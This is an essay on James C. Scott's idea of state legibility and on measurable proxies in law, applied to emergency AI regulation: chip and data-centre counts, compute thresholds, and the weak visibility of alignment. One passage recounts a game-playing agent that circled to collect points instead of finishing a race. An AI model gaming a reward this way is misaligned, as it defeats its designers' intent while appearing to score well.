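# State legibility and measurable proxies in emergency AI regulation

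## How states make things countable, and what can be counted in AI

Legibility is the political scientist James C. Scott's word for how far a state can see, record and compare what it governs. In *Seeing Like a State* (2020, first published in 1998), Scott argues that governments simplify people, land and resources so that officials can count them, and that acting on the simplified picture has sometimes ended in disaster. Scott wrote about forests, cities and farms, but his argument raises the question of whether governments in an AI emergency would regulate what they can count and neglect what matters more.

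Officials can count computer chips. With more difficulty, they can measure the computation used to build an AI system or count the systems above some size. It is much harder to quantify what users have connected a system to, or whether it does what its makers intend. Emergency regulation means binding rules or orders that a government adopts under pressure within days to months of a shock. An order halting large AI projects a week after an AI system disabled a power grid would qualify, but the European Union's AI Act does not, because it took years to negotiate.

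### The forest and the timber table

Treasury officials in eighteenth-century Germany mostly wanted to know how much money a forest's timber would bring in each year. Under the older method, foresters divided the woods into one plot for each year a tree took to grow, then cut one plot a year on the assumption that equal plots held equal timber. But the maps were poor and the large, valuable trees grew unevenly, so yields varied too much for the treasury to plan around. Officials also saw a wood shortage coming and feared it would send peasants into the state's forests for firewood.

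Scott's *Seeing Like a State* describes how foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed a better way to count trees between about 1765 and 1800. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast across a surveyed sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so the nails left over showed how many trees of each size he had tagged. Beckmann had chosen the plot as typical, so foresters could scale the count up to the whole forest and estimate revenue from assumed prices. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, would contain at each size, and checked the results against real trees. With the resulting tables and a few field tests, a forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of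 a forest quite closely.

The tables recorded the volume of commercial wood and omitted nearly everything else. Villagers used leaves for fodder and thatch, twigs for bedding and fences, and bark for medicine and tanning. They grazed animals, hunted and burned charcoal in the woods. Almost none of these uses produced revenue, and the tables had no column for them. Officials did watch for poaching, which cost the crown money. The tables also left out insects, birds, mosses and shrubs.

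Foresters had so far changed only their paperwork, but they then began to grow forests that suited the tables, a step Scott treats as decisive. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. The historian Henry Lowood, whom Scott quotes, wrote that such forests "transformed the Normalbaum from abstraction to reality". Norway spruce and Scotch pine replaced the broadleaf species, which had made up about three quarters of the species in the old woods.

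The new forest was easier to run. Crews with little training could work from written rules, merchants got logs of even size, and foresters could test a fertiliser on trees that were otherwise alike. The plan never fully succeeded, because of storms and pests and because the neighbours kept grazing and poaching. Still, for the first generation of trees, which might take eighty years to mature, it reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and raised the return on the land, as the treasury wanted. From the start, it harmed peasants who had relied on the old woods for grazing, food and medicines. Yields fell in the second generation, and Scott bases an explanation of failure on that decline.

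### Fields, owners and names

To tax land, an official needs to know how big a field is, roughly what it is worth and who owes the money. In much of rural Europe an outsider could not get usable answers. People might describe a field by the number of cows it could feed, or by the days it took to plough. This was more useful to a farmer than area, since a hectare of bog feeds fewer cows than a hectare of good pasture. But a tax office could not add one district's "two-cow" fields to another's. Ownership was also complicated, because several groups could have rights to the same land. One family might have the right to crop a strip during the growing season, the whole village to graze it after the harvest, and poorer households to gather the fallen grain.

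The state responded with a uniform unit and a cadastral survey, a map of every parcel of land linked to a register of its area, its assessed value and the person liable for the tax. France adopted the metric system in the 1790s and began a national cadastre in 1807. An official in Paris could now compare villages without having seen them. The register left out the grazing and gleaning, and most of what the farmer had meant by counting in cows.

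According to Scott, the register then began to change how land was owned. Its form had room for one owner per parcel, which favoured single-owner property. Once courts and buyers relied on the map, people whose rights were not on it struggled to defend them, and officials came to treat shared land as an anomaly to correct.

Personal names show the same effect on a smaller scale. Scott describes a Welshman who gave his name in court as John, ap Thomas, ap William and so on through earlier generations ("ap" means "son of"). His neighbours could identify him exactly from such a name, but a clerk could not. The court needed a fixed surname for its records, so it had him take the name of his village.

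### What the state wants it for

Scott described the premodern state as "partially blind" (quoted in Rinehart, 2024, *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*). Rulers knew little about their subjects' wealth, harvests, whereabouts or even identity. They traditionally wanted to know more so that they could collect taxes, conscript soldiers and prevent rebellion. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, arguing that it would let the king review the condition of the whole realm in an hour without leaving his office.

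Legibility need not be sinister, because it increases what a state can do without determining the purpose. A vaccination campaign has to know how many children live in each district and which of them have had a first dose. After a flood, rescuers need to know who lived in the valley. Many French villagers wanted uniform measures themselves, because lords who collected rent in grain could quietly enlarge the basket. Scott's starkest example of harm comes from Amsterdam under German occupation, where in 1941 the city's statistical office drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The occupiers used such records for deportation. Scott notes that the same knowledge could in principle have been used to feed those people.

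Legibility also comes in degrees, and companies as well as states pursue it. Facebook, which had far more data about each person than any eighteenth-century treasury could have collected, sorts its users into interest groups for advertisers. But in a 2019 Pew survey that Rinehart cites, 13 percent of users thought their categories described them very accurately and 46 percent somewhat accurately, while 27 percent felt misdescribed and another 11 percent had no categories.

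### The parts of an AI system

An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often billions, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote one by one. Developers set those numbers through *training*, in which the program processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data and a procedure adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. *Inference* is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available, though the threshold differs between laws.

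Training and inference both consist of vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations. These are counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, and some laws already attach duties to models above a set amount. *Inference compute* is the number of operations the model uses each time it runs. FLOPs are often confused with FLOP/s, which measures how many operations a chip can perform per second.

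The remaining terms concern how a model behaves and how it is used. *Alignment* is how far a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. *Deployment context* is who uses the model, with what tools, permissions and safeguards, and for what. The same model, with the same training compute, might suggest recipes in a chat window or, with the right permissions, change settings on a hospital's computer network.

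### What an outsider can count

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because they are physical, expensive, and made by very few suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading-edge chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory inside them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most complex machines the factories depend on. Anyone who wants a count therefore needs to ask only a handful of companies. Counts are much less reliable for smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips into China by the end of 2025.

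"Chips' worth" is there because chips differ, and analysts need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. The conversion in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates is short:

H100-equivalents = total peak operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

This measure is computing's equivalent of the standard tree. It includes only a chip's theoretical top speed in one number format, the 8-bit arithmetic common in training, and leaves out its memory, its networking and the work it is actually doing. As with timber, this narrowing makes it possible to add up a mixed stock of hardware.

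Large data centres are visible too, because they run hot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* makes the point that a company can hardly hide the chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. Take a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI feeds the number and size of the fans into a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and gets 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. A permit for the site gives almost exactly the same figure. From cooling the analysts work back to the electricity that the computers draw, and from electricity to chips:

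number of chips = computing power in watts ÷ (watts per chip × overheads for servers and other equipment)

Where they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was acquiring at the time.

The method is fairly accurate but sometimes badly wrong. Epoch AI believes that 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But when its analysts mistook one kind of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. As of December 3, 2026, the group's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Permits and company statements also have gaps, so the Federation of American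 Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on them.

Counting a site's chips does not show who uses them or for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". At peak speed, that much hardware could perform 10²⁶ operations, a very large training run, in about three days, though real runs fall well short of peak speed and would take longer. The fans outside would look much the same if the chips were answering customers' questions instead. Owners and users are also often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents.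 About half of OpenAI's computing over the year went to research and training and half to inference, but that split is based on reported figures about the company's spending, which satellites cannot supply. A count of the world's AI chips would also include many that frontier developers don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply.

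Developers know how much compute they used for training, but outsiders mostly have to estimate it, and developers have become less willing to share the figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found training compute among the topics on which they were most secretive. The average score had dropped from 58 to about 40 in a year, partly because the index had changed its criteria and added companies, but some firms had clearly become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, had given a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave none in 2025. The index scores disclosure of compute for the final training run separately from disclosure of the total including experiments. A government can order a company to hand over both figures, but, like the income on a tax return, they would be precise and still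 depend on the person who reported them.

Counting AI models requires deciding which ones are large enough to include and then finding them. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030, and warns that models trained with less compute are less likely to have a public record.

Outsiders can see little of a model's deployment context, although the developer's logs may record much of it. The index covers how much people use a model, what share of the use is commercial, which government contracts involve it and what misuse the company has found. Usage and its effects on society were as opaque as training compute in the index's results, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the problem as industry-wide. Even the developer may lack some of this information once it has released a model for anyone to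 download, because other people then run the model on their own machines and keep any logs.

Alignment has no agreed unit, and it can't be seen in a photograph or a shipping record. The closest thing to a count is a score on a test of the model's behaviour. Companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the work, and that only some gave outside evaluators access before release. Even the developer, with full access to the model, sees its behaviour only in the cases it has thought to examine.

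## Scott's explanation of why simplification fails

Scott uses four conditions to explain why governments impose schemes like the planted forests on whole societies, and a separate theory of practical knowledge to explain why the schemes fail. He wrote at the start of the book that he was making no general case against planning or the state, but readers who merge the two explanations tend to conclude that he thought any government that counts things is heading for disaster.

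### Four conditions for a disaster

In the introduction to *Seeing Like a State*, Scott traces the worst episodes of state-led social engineering to four conditions that occurred together. First, officials had sorted people and land into standard administrative categories, as the foresters and tax surveyors did. Second, leaders held an ideology Scott calls high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific lines. He regards it as a faith that relies on the prestige of science but lacks its doubts. Third, an authoritarian state was willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design. Fourth, civil society, meaning the unions, parties, churches and other bodies through which people might organise against a plan, was too weak to resist.

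Legibility gives a government the capacity to remake society, and high modernism gives it the desire to do so. Authoritarian power lets it override objections, and a weak civil society leaves nobody to stop it. Scott writes that "all four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster". If one is missing, a scheme may still waste money or hurt people, but it should not end in catastrophe. The claim does not imply that the four together always produce one. Elsewhere in the introduction, Scott makes the stronger claim that authoritarian schemes inevitably fail when they shut out local knowledge. Even if that is true, a government that met all four conditions but listened to its farmers might avoid disaster.

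Scott did not count the conditions consistently. In a later chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he lists three because he treats administrative ordering as part of high modernism, which he describes there as a far more ambitious form of the wish to order society administratively. An online essay, *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), quotes this shorter list as the book's core thesis. The difference matters when applying the theory to AI, because a government that keeps a register of large AI models already meets one condition on the longer list but meets none on the shorter list until it wants to redesign society.

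Scott thinks leaders most easily seize emergency powers during war, revolution, depression and struggles for national liberation, which is also when the civil society organisations that might oppose them are weakest. By contrast, he thinks high modernism could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens in a parliamentary system.

Scott makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that states have to simplify what they govern, and that the simplified picture leaves out things that matter. The tax registers and timber tables are good evidence for this. The strong claim, which rests on far fewer cases, is that acting on the simplified picture under the other three conditions ends in disaster.

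### The second generation of trees

German foresters took about a century to see clearly what was wrong with the new forests. The first planted generation was so profitable that few owners thought of returning to mixed woods. According to a forestry study that Scott quotes, the later loss of timber was 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

Scott acknowledges that his account of the causes is a simplification. Crews cleared away the underbrush, fallen branches and dead trees that had sheltered insects, birds and mammals that helped build the soil. The debris also no longer rotted into the ground, and the soil became thinner and poorer. Trees of one species and one age also fell together in storms and gave the pests that specialised in spruce an unbroken supply of food. The first generation had apparently done so well partly because it was living on nutrients that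 the old forest had built up, and the timber tables did not record soil.

The foresters noticed, and tried to put back some of what they had removed. They hung boxes for the birds that had nested in hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after. Scott thinks the results were mixed because the foresters were still growing a single species.

Retellings often make this story more dramatic than it was. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, for example, writes in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) that the result was the death of the forest. Scott uses the German word for forest death, *Waldsterben*, only for the worst cases, and a forest that has lost a quarter of its yield is still producing three quarters. The treasury might not even have regretted the decision. At an interest rate of 3 percent a year, a loss that arrives after eighty years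 counts for less than a tenth of the same loss today:

1 ÷ 1.03⁸⁰ ≈ 0.094

The peasants, who lost out from the beginning, had a much better case against the scheme. The forest shows how something left out of a table can later damage what the table measured. The forest is weak evidence that simplification ends in catastrophe, and Scott himself offers it as a metaphor.

### Métis

Scott begins his general explanation of failure with strikes in which workers follow every rule exactly. Production nearly stops, because any factory depends on countless unwritten shortcuts and adjustments. He concludes that a formal plan always depends on informal practices that it did not create and can't replace. If planners ignore or suppress those practices, the plan fails.

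Scott uses the Greek word *métis* for practical, local knowledge that people gain by experience and find hard to put into rules. In the lower Shire Valley, in what is now Malawi, British colonial officers told farmers to build ridges across their fields to prevent erosion. The farmers refused, and the officers took this for backwardness. Later research vindicated the farmers. On the valley's sandy soil, the ridges collapsed in the rains and led to deeper gullies than before, and in the dry season they dried out and exposed the roots to white ants. The officers' method was sound in general, but the farmers knew it didn't work there, even if they might not have been able to explain why in terms an agronomist would accept.

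Métis is tied to a place and a task, so people can lose it all at once. A farmer who moves fifty miles to unfamiliar soil may know little more about it than the official who sent him. Not all métis is worth keeping. Scott is glad that matches replaced flint and tinder, and he accepts that practical knowledge has often gone together with monopoly and exclusion. He claims only that formal schemes can't work without some of it.

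Crude rules do more damage in some tasks than in others. Soviet collective farms were reasonably good at growing wheat, rye and maize, but notably bad at producing fruit, vegetables and eggs, most of which came from members' tiny private plots. Scott compares wheat with raspberries. Wheat survives rough treatment, and a combine can harvest it. Raspberries need particular soil, yearly pruning and several pickings by hand, and they can spoil within hours. A crude rule therefore does much less damage to wheat, an important qualification that Scott himself makes to his argument.

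### Tanzania's villages

At independence, about 11 million of Tanzania's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Julius Nyerere, the first president, wanted to move them into villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors, and where people would do some of their farming together. He called the policy *ujamaa*, or familyhood, and for years he insisted that nobody should be forced to join. But the results disappointed him, and in December 1973 he made living in a village compulsory.

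The campaign that followed gave planners even less time than the 1970 rehearsal in the Dodoma region, when they had allowed themselves one day to plan each village. They put many of the villages along main roads, where officials could reach them easily. Soldiers and militia supplied the trucks, and many families saw their houses burned so that they could not go back. Scott reports that the government moved at least 5 million people between 1973 and 1976, and that roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent farming. Usable plots were a long walk away, too far for people to guard their crops against pests. Crowding encouraged cholera and cattle disease. Agricultural officers told farmers who had grown bananas and beans among their coffee to plant each crop separately, in straight rows, which were easier to inspect.

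Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere said the 1.2 billion shillings spent on it would have bought every family a cow. Scott blames forced villagisation, but the general order came only in December 1973, so it can hardly have caused that year's imports by itself. Leander Schneider, a political scientist who worked through the Tanzanian archives, concludes more cautiously that villagisation contributed to a food crisis, according to Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy in Tanzania*.

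Officials had an incentive to report progress in numbers because their careers depended on it. They reported people moved, wells drilled and tons of fertiliser delivered. A few truckloads of angry families at a site marked with surveyors' stakes counted as one village. Nyerere told his party that the number of people living in villages was about 2 million in 1973, 9.1 million in 1975 and, in a later report, 13,065,000. He took this to mean that some 70 percent of the population had moved house in about three years. That is far more than the "at least" 5 million that Scott gives. Part of the gap may come from districts where officials declared existing settlements to be planned villages, which added residents to the total without moving them. Retellings can also understate the number of people relocated, as Good Authority does when it refers to "thousands".

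Two details fit the four conditions well. First, wealthy districts such as Kilimanjaro were better able to resist the plan and mostly escaped it. Their farmers already lived close together, the state needed the revenue from their crops, and they had an unusually large number of relatives and neighbours in the civil service. Second, there was less coercion than in the Soviet Union, and much less harm. DeLong notes that Scott thinks high estimates of around 10 million deaths from Soviet collectivisation have become more credible. Scott attributes the difference partly to a weaker state that was unwilling to use Stalin's methods, and partly to peasants who fled, smuggled and dragged their feet.

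### What historians dispute

Scott and Schneider disagree about what ruined the villages. Scott thinks the brutality and haste made things worse, but that dwelling on them misses the point. He argues that even with more time and less brutality, the government could never have gathered the information such a plan required. *The Drama of Development* (Bähre and Lecocq, 2007) summarises Schneider's argument, which puts much less weight on the orderly, geometrical plan. Schneider thinks authoritarian rule and the struggles it caused should be at the centre of the explanation, whereas Scott treats them as a precondition.

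The Ruvuma Development Association was a group of fifteen communal villages in the remote south-west, which young local activists began setting up in 1960, years before the national policy. The villages ran their own school, mill and marketing association, and their neighbours envied them. Then the government ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco. The villagers thought it would be unprofitable and protested. In 1968 the ruling party banned the association and seized its assets. The villages had received so much outside money that nobody can say how sound their finances were, but their experience suggests that people could live and farm in villages when they made the decisions themselves. This supports Schneider, since the trouble began when officials would not accept a refusal. It also supports Scott, because the villagers knew something about tobacco that the officials didn't.

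Scott ranked Schneider's later book above every other study of villagisation, in a recommendation that AbeBooks reproduces.

The historian Priya Lal (2012) objects to the picture of a single-minded state. *Self-Reliance and the State* draws on newspapers, archives and interviews with elderly villagers to show that ujamaa had competing aims. Nyerere wanted tractors and clinics, but he also idealised the traditional African family and told villages not to depend on the government. If so, high modernism was only one of the ideas behind ujamaa. Lal is a little unfair to Scott, though. She says that he explains villagisation "simply" as an attempt to make people easier to control. Scott calls the campaign largely a development and welfare project, and says that control was *also* an aim, alongside delivering services.

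Bähre and Lecocq doubt that the state could see much. They point out that African governments have often had incomplete censuses, poor land records and tax systems that barely work, so officials were trying to create legibility and use it at the same time. They also note that Scott can blame the plan when a scheme fails and credit the people who quietly departed from the plan when it works. This makes his theory hard to test, which seems a more serious problem than any of the disputes about Tanzania.

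Scott answered a similar complaint about local detail in 2005. He wrote that a battle looks confusing from the middle of a skirmish, but that larger patterns are visible from further away. Bähre and Lecocq reply that the skirmishes themselves may be the pattern.

### Hayek and the market

DeLong agrees with nearly everything Scott says about planners but complains that economists had already said it. In the 1930s and 1940s, Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planning board could run an economy well, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. Each person knows a little about particular machines, customers or fields. Much of this knowledge is incomplete, some of it is contradictory, and nobody can collect it all in one office. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions with the people on the spot, who have the knowledge and a reason to use it. DeLong thinks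 Scott played down his debt to Hayek because he feared readers would take the book for a defence of free markets.

Scott writes in his introduction that large-scale capitalism imposes uniformity just as much as the state does, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay". His best example is a peanut-growing scheme that a Unilever subsidiary and the colonial government ran jointly in Tanganyika after the Second World War. The planners, who aimed to clear 3 million acres, spent nine weeks surveying the land, much of that from the air, and relied on general figures for tractors and fertiliser. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the area and harvested fewer nuts than they had sown.

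DeLong thinks the parallel has not been demonstrated. People buy tasteless, machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap. Companies that try to turn their workers into automatons usually fail, and competitors who value skill take their customers. Large companies also create métis of their own, such as the experience airline pilots gain in simulators. DeLong seems mostly right on this point, because a company that is losing money has to stop sooner than a ministry does, and a government backed the peanut scheme.

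A company can misread its own business for a long time if nobody loses money from it. Rinehart gives two examples. Twitter overstated its daily users for three years, by up to 1.9 million a quarter, and Meta's staff found in 2021 that their systems were bad at detecting vaccine-hesitant comments in English and almost useless in other languages. Hayek's solution depends on the people on the spot knowing what is going on and bearing the consequences of their mistakes. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, as it does with pollution, they have less reason to use what they know.

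### Cases chosen because they failed

DeLong also asks why Scott began with German forests rather than English farms. A century or so earlier, English farmers had used systematic experiments to find crop rotations that were both profitable and sustainable. The political scientist David Laitin criticized Scott's choice of cases more generally in a 1999 review. He called the book magisterial but its evidence selective, since an author who can choose from all of history will always find cases that fit.

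This objection damages some of Scott's claims more than others. Disasters are the right cases for testing the claim that disasters require all four conditions, though it would be better if someone other than Scott had chosen them. One catastrophe in a free country with a lively civil society would count heavily against that claim. But a collection of failures can't show how often simplification leads to failure, because that would also require counting the land registers, censuses and vaccination programmes that worked. Scott doesn't claim to know the rate, but people who cite him as a warning against a new rule often write as if he did.

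Russell Hardin, another political scientist, disagreed with Scott. He thought collective farming failed because of bad incentives and that local knowledge had little to do with it. Scott's own evidence partly supports this. Work on Tanzania's communal fields hardly ever brought the villagers a profit, so they looked after their private plots instead. But incentives don't explain why officials built villages on land too dry to farm.

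### What a state gains by seeing

A state can also do harm when it knows too little about its people. The French crown in the seventeenth century had no reliable record of who could afford to pay tax. Many communities didn't pay the main land tax, and according to research Scott cites, none paid more than a third of its assessment. The crown made up the difference by forcing loans, selling offices and, worst of all, quartering soldiers in towns, which often ruined the towns. A proper land register would have been intrusive, but less harmful than these measures.

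A housing programme in Cape Town after apartheid had more mixed results. Bähre did fieldwork on it and found that legibility helped the government build houses but also contributed to violence over who was entitled to one, which local strongmen exploited. Bähre and Lecocq count the same records as both a success and a failure.

The two cases suggest that a government which refused to simplify would often have to act more crudely. Neither isolates the effect of legibility, since states that keep good records usually have other strengths too.

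### AI rules in a democracy

Administrative ordering is the easiest of the four conditions to find in AI regulation. Laws that set a training compute threshold are one example, and a register of chips would be another.

High modernism is much harder to find in such rules. An official can adopt a compute threshold while thinking it crude and without wanting to redesign society. Any high modernists in AI are more likely to be developers who expect their systems to transform medicine, schooling and government. Scott allowed that businessmen could be high modernists, although they needed the state to carry out their plans. A government that rebuilt its schools and benefit offices around AI, on the advice of such developers and over the objections of teachers and claimants, would resemble the disasters Scott described far more closely than one that regulated AI by counting chips.

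A democratic government can coerce companies, and the chip industry is concentrated enough that a few orders would have a large effect. Courts and legislatures limit this power in normal times. An emergency could loosen those limits, and this is the condition most likely to change quickly.

The companies are in a very different position from Tanzania's peasants. They can sue, lobby, hire experts and threaten to move abroad, which makes them closer to the farmers of Kilimanjaro, whose revenue and connections spared them from forced resettlement. That strength protects the companies, but a nurse who has to work with a badly designed AI system, or a small developer caught by a rule written for large companies, may have very little say. For them, civil society could be weak even in a country where the regulated industry is powerful.

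The people with practical knowledge also have different incentives in AI. Farmers in the Shire Valley had every reason to be right about ridges, because they would go hungry if they were wrong. An AI developer knows far more about its models than any regulator, but it has a commercial motive to slant what it reports, and much of the harm may fall on other people if it is mistaken. Regulators have to get their knowledge of the models from developers, so Scott's advice to respect local knowledge is harder to follow here.

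The strong claim gives little reason to expect a Scott-style disaster from counting chips or operations in a working democracy. The weak claim does apply, and critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball, who has used Scott against compute thresholds, can more safely rely on it. How much an incomplete count would matter depends partly on the argument between Scott and Schneider over why thin plans fail. If no office can ever gather enough information, open hearings and good intentions won't fix a bad measure, but if the main cause is that rulers refuse to listen, a democracy has some chance of noticing the problem and amending the rule.

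The more likely failure is that officials under pressure to show results report what they can count, as they did when they recorded a truckload of families as a completed village. The number then improves whether or not the problem does. Scott treats this as an ordinary fault of bureaucracies that one-party rule made worse, so it can happen without a dictator or a utopian plan. In Scott's cases, the victims were mostly the people whom the state had described too simply. In an AI emergency, if a government counted chips but ignored what the models running on them were doing, the victims would be the public that the rule was supposed to protect.

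## Measurable proxies in law

A government can count something without making a rule about it, as when a census records how many people in a district are over eighty. If lawmakers then require everyone over eighty to retake the driving test, they have made age a *proxy* for whether people can still drive safely. A proxy is something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what its makers care about.

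Legibility is how much officials can see of an activity, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in that they act on. A public register of data centres makes computing more legible. An order closing every data centre above a certain size uses size as a proxy for danger. A law can also base duties on a figure that officials can't see for themselves, such as the number of operations in a training run, if companies have to report it.

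### Why a crude rule can be the better one

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, compares two instructions for a police officer. Under one, she may ticket every driver above 55 miles per hour and nobody else. Under the other, she has to "ensure safe driving". With the speed limit, she needs to establish only how fast the driver was going. She can't decide that 50 is reckless in fog, or let off a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road. With the broader instruction she can do both, but she has to work out what safe driving is each time, and drivers have to guess what she will decide.

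The speed limit is *over-inclusive* because it covers cases its purpose does not require, like the careful driver at 60, and *under-inclusive* because it misses cases its purpose does require, like the driver in the fog. Schauer gives the minimum driving age of sixteen as another rule with both faults. On his account, a generalisation becomes a rule only when officials follow it even where it gives the wrong answer. An examiner who licensed any sufficiently mature fifteen-year-old would be treating age as evidence of maturity rather than as a rule.

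How well a proxy fits depends on the rule's purpose. The Institute for Law and AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* illustrates this with a hypothetical rule from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, "no vehicles in the park". If the aim is to keep out diesel fumes, the rule needlessly excludes vehicles that don't produce any. If the aim is to stop loud music, it misses speakers carried in by hand. Similarly, a cap on AI chips might work quite well for slowing down the largest developers but very poorly for protecting a power grid from a model that already exists.

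Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, defend rules that regulators know will catch some innocent people. Travellers entering or leaving the United States have to report cash above $10,000. Carrying the cash is legal, but people who carry that much are far more likely than other travellers to be laundering money or dealing drugs. Courts have often disliked this kind of reasoning. In 1961 New York's highest court struck down a ban on selling magazines without covers. Retailers could claim refunds on unsold copies by sending back only the covers, so a coverless magazine on sale was nearly always a sign of fraud. The court still objected that some sellers might be innocent.

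Schauer and Zeckhauser reply that the alternatives rely on the same guesswork, but less openly. In Florida, anyone with more than 28 grams of cocaine is guilty of trafficking. Illinois requires proof of an intent to sell, but juries there may infer the intent from the quantity. A heavy user with a large supply therefore runs about the same risk of being convicted as a dealer in both states, but only Florida publishes the threshold. An AI regulator with orders to stop "dangerous models" would also need some way of choosing which models to examine first. Its staff might well go by size, the developer's reputation or a hunch, which outsiders would find harder to criticise than a published number.

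Some philosophers, including Douglas Husak and Judith Jarvis Thomson, think it is unjust to hold people responsible because of the category they fall into. This objection seems strong when the penalty is prison, but much weaker when a company has to file a report or submit to an inspection.

### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose there are 100 AI models and 10 are dangerous. A rule flags the 20 models above a certain size, and 9 of those are dangerous. The rule is over-inclusive because it flags 11 harmless models, and under-inclusive because it misses 1 dangerous model.

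The rule separates dangerous models from harmless ones well, since 45 percent of the flagged models are dangerous, compared with 1.25 percent of the other 80. But more than half of the flagged models are harmless, and the eleven companies with those models may complain with some justice.

Suppose smaller models then become more capable, so that size becomes a weaker sign of danger. The rule still flags 20 models, but only 5 of them are dangerous. It now misses more dangerous models and also flags more harmless ones, because a harmless model replaces each dangerous one that drops out of the flagged group. If size were unrelated to danger, the 20 flagged models would include 2 dangerous ones on average.

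| | Close link | Weaker link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Harmless models flagged | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 45% | 25% | 10% |

The regulator would flag 20 models in every column. With the weaker link, and no way to tell the remaining 80 models apart, it would have to flag 64 more to expect to find another 4 dangerous ones and return to the earlier total of 9. It would then be regulating 84 models, 75 of them harmless.

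Whether the rule is worth having depends on the costs. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and H the cost of regulating a harmless one, and assume that regulation makes a dangerous model safe. With the close link, the three options cost:

- no regulation: 10M
- the size rule: M + 11H
- regulating every model: 90H

The size rule is the best of the three if a miss is between about 1.2 and 79 times as bad as a needless intervention. With the weaker link, this range shrinks to between 3 and 15 times. With no link, the rule is never better than both alternatives. People who disagree widely about the relative harm of a miss can therefore still find a good proxy useful, but they need to estimate that harm fairly closely for a poor one to be useful. On these numbers, someone who thinks a miss would be thousands of times as bad as a needless intervention should prefer to regulate every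 model.

### How proxies go wrong

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of its finishing place. It learned to drive in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. Engineers call the gap between what designers want and what a system does *misspecification*. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies the word to legal rules that rely on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

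The article's cases have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. It is more useful to separate these causes: a proxy can fit poorly from the start, fit less well as technology changes, be gamed, or draw effort away from whatever nobody measures.

Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the United States, is an example of poor fit. It defined an autonomous vehicle partly by its use of artificial intelligence, which it defined as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon noticed that this covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Although nobody had tried to evade the law and cars had hardly changed, the legislature had to repeal it and pass a more detailed one.

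American export controls on supercomputers show how a legal proxy can drift from its purpose. The government wanted to stop hostile countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and foreign companies sold them too, so the limit increasingly held back American exporters without stopping anyone from getting a computer. The Clinton administration raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million operations per second, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link many ordinary machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, which no limit on single machines could prevent. The government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until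 2006. A threshold for AI training can drift similarly as developers learn to get the same results with less computing.

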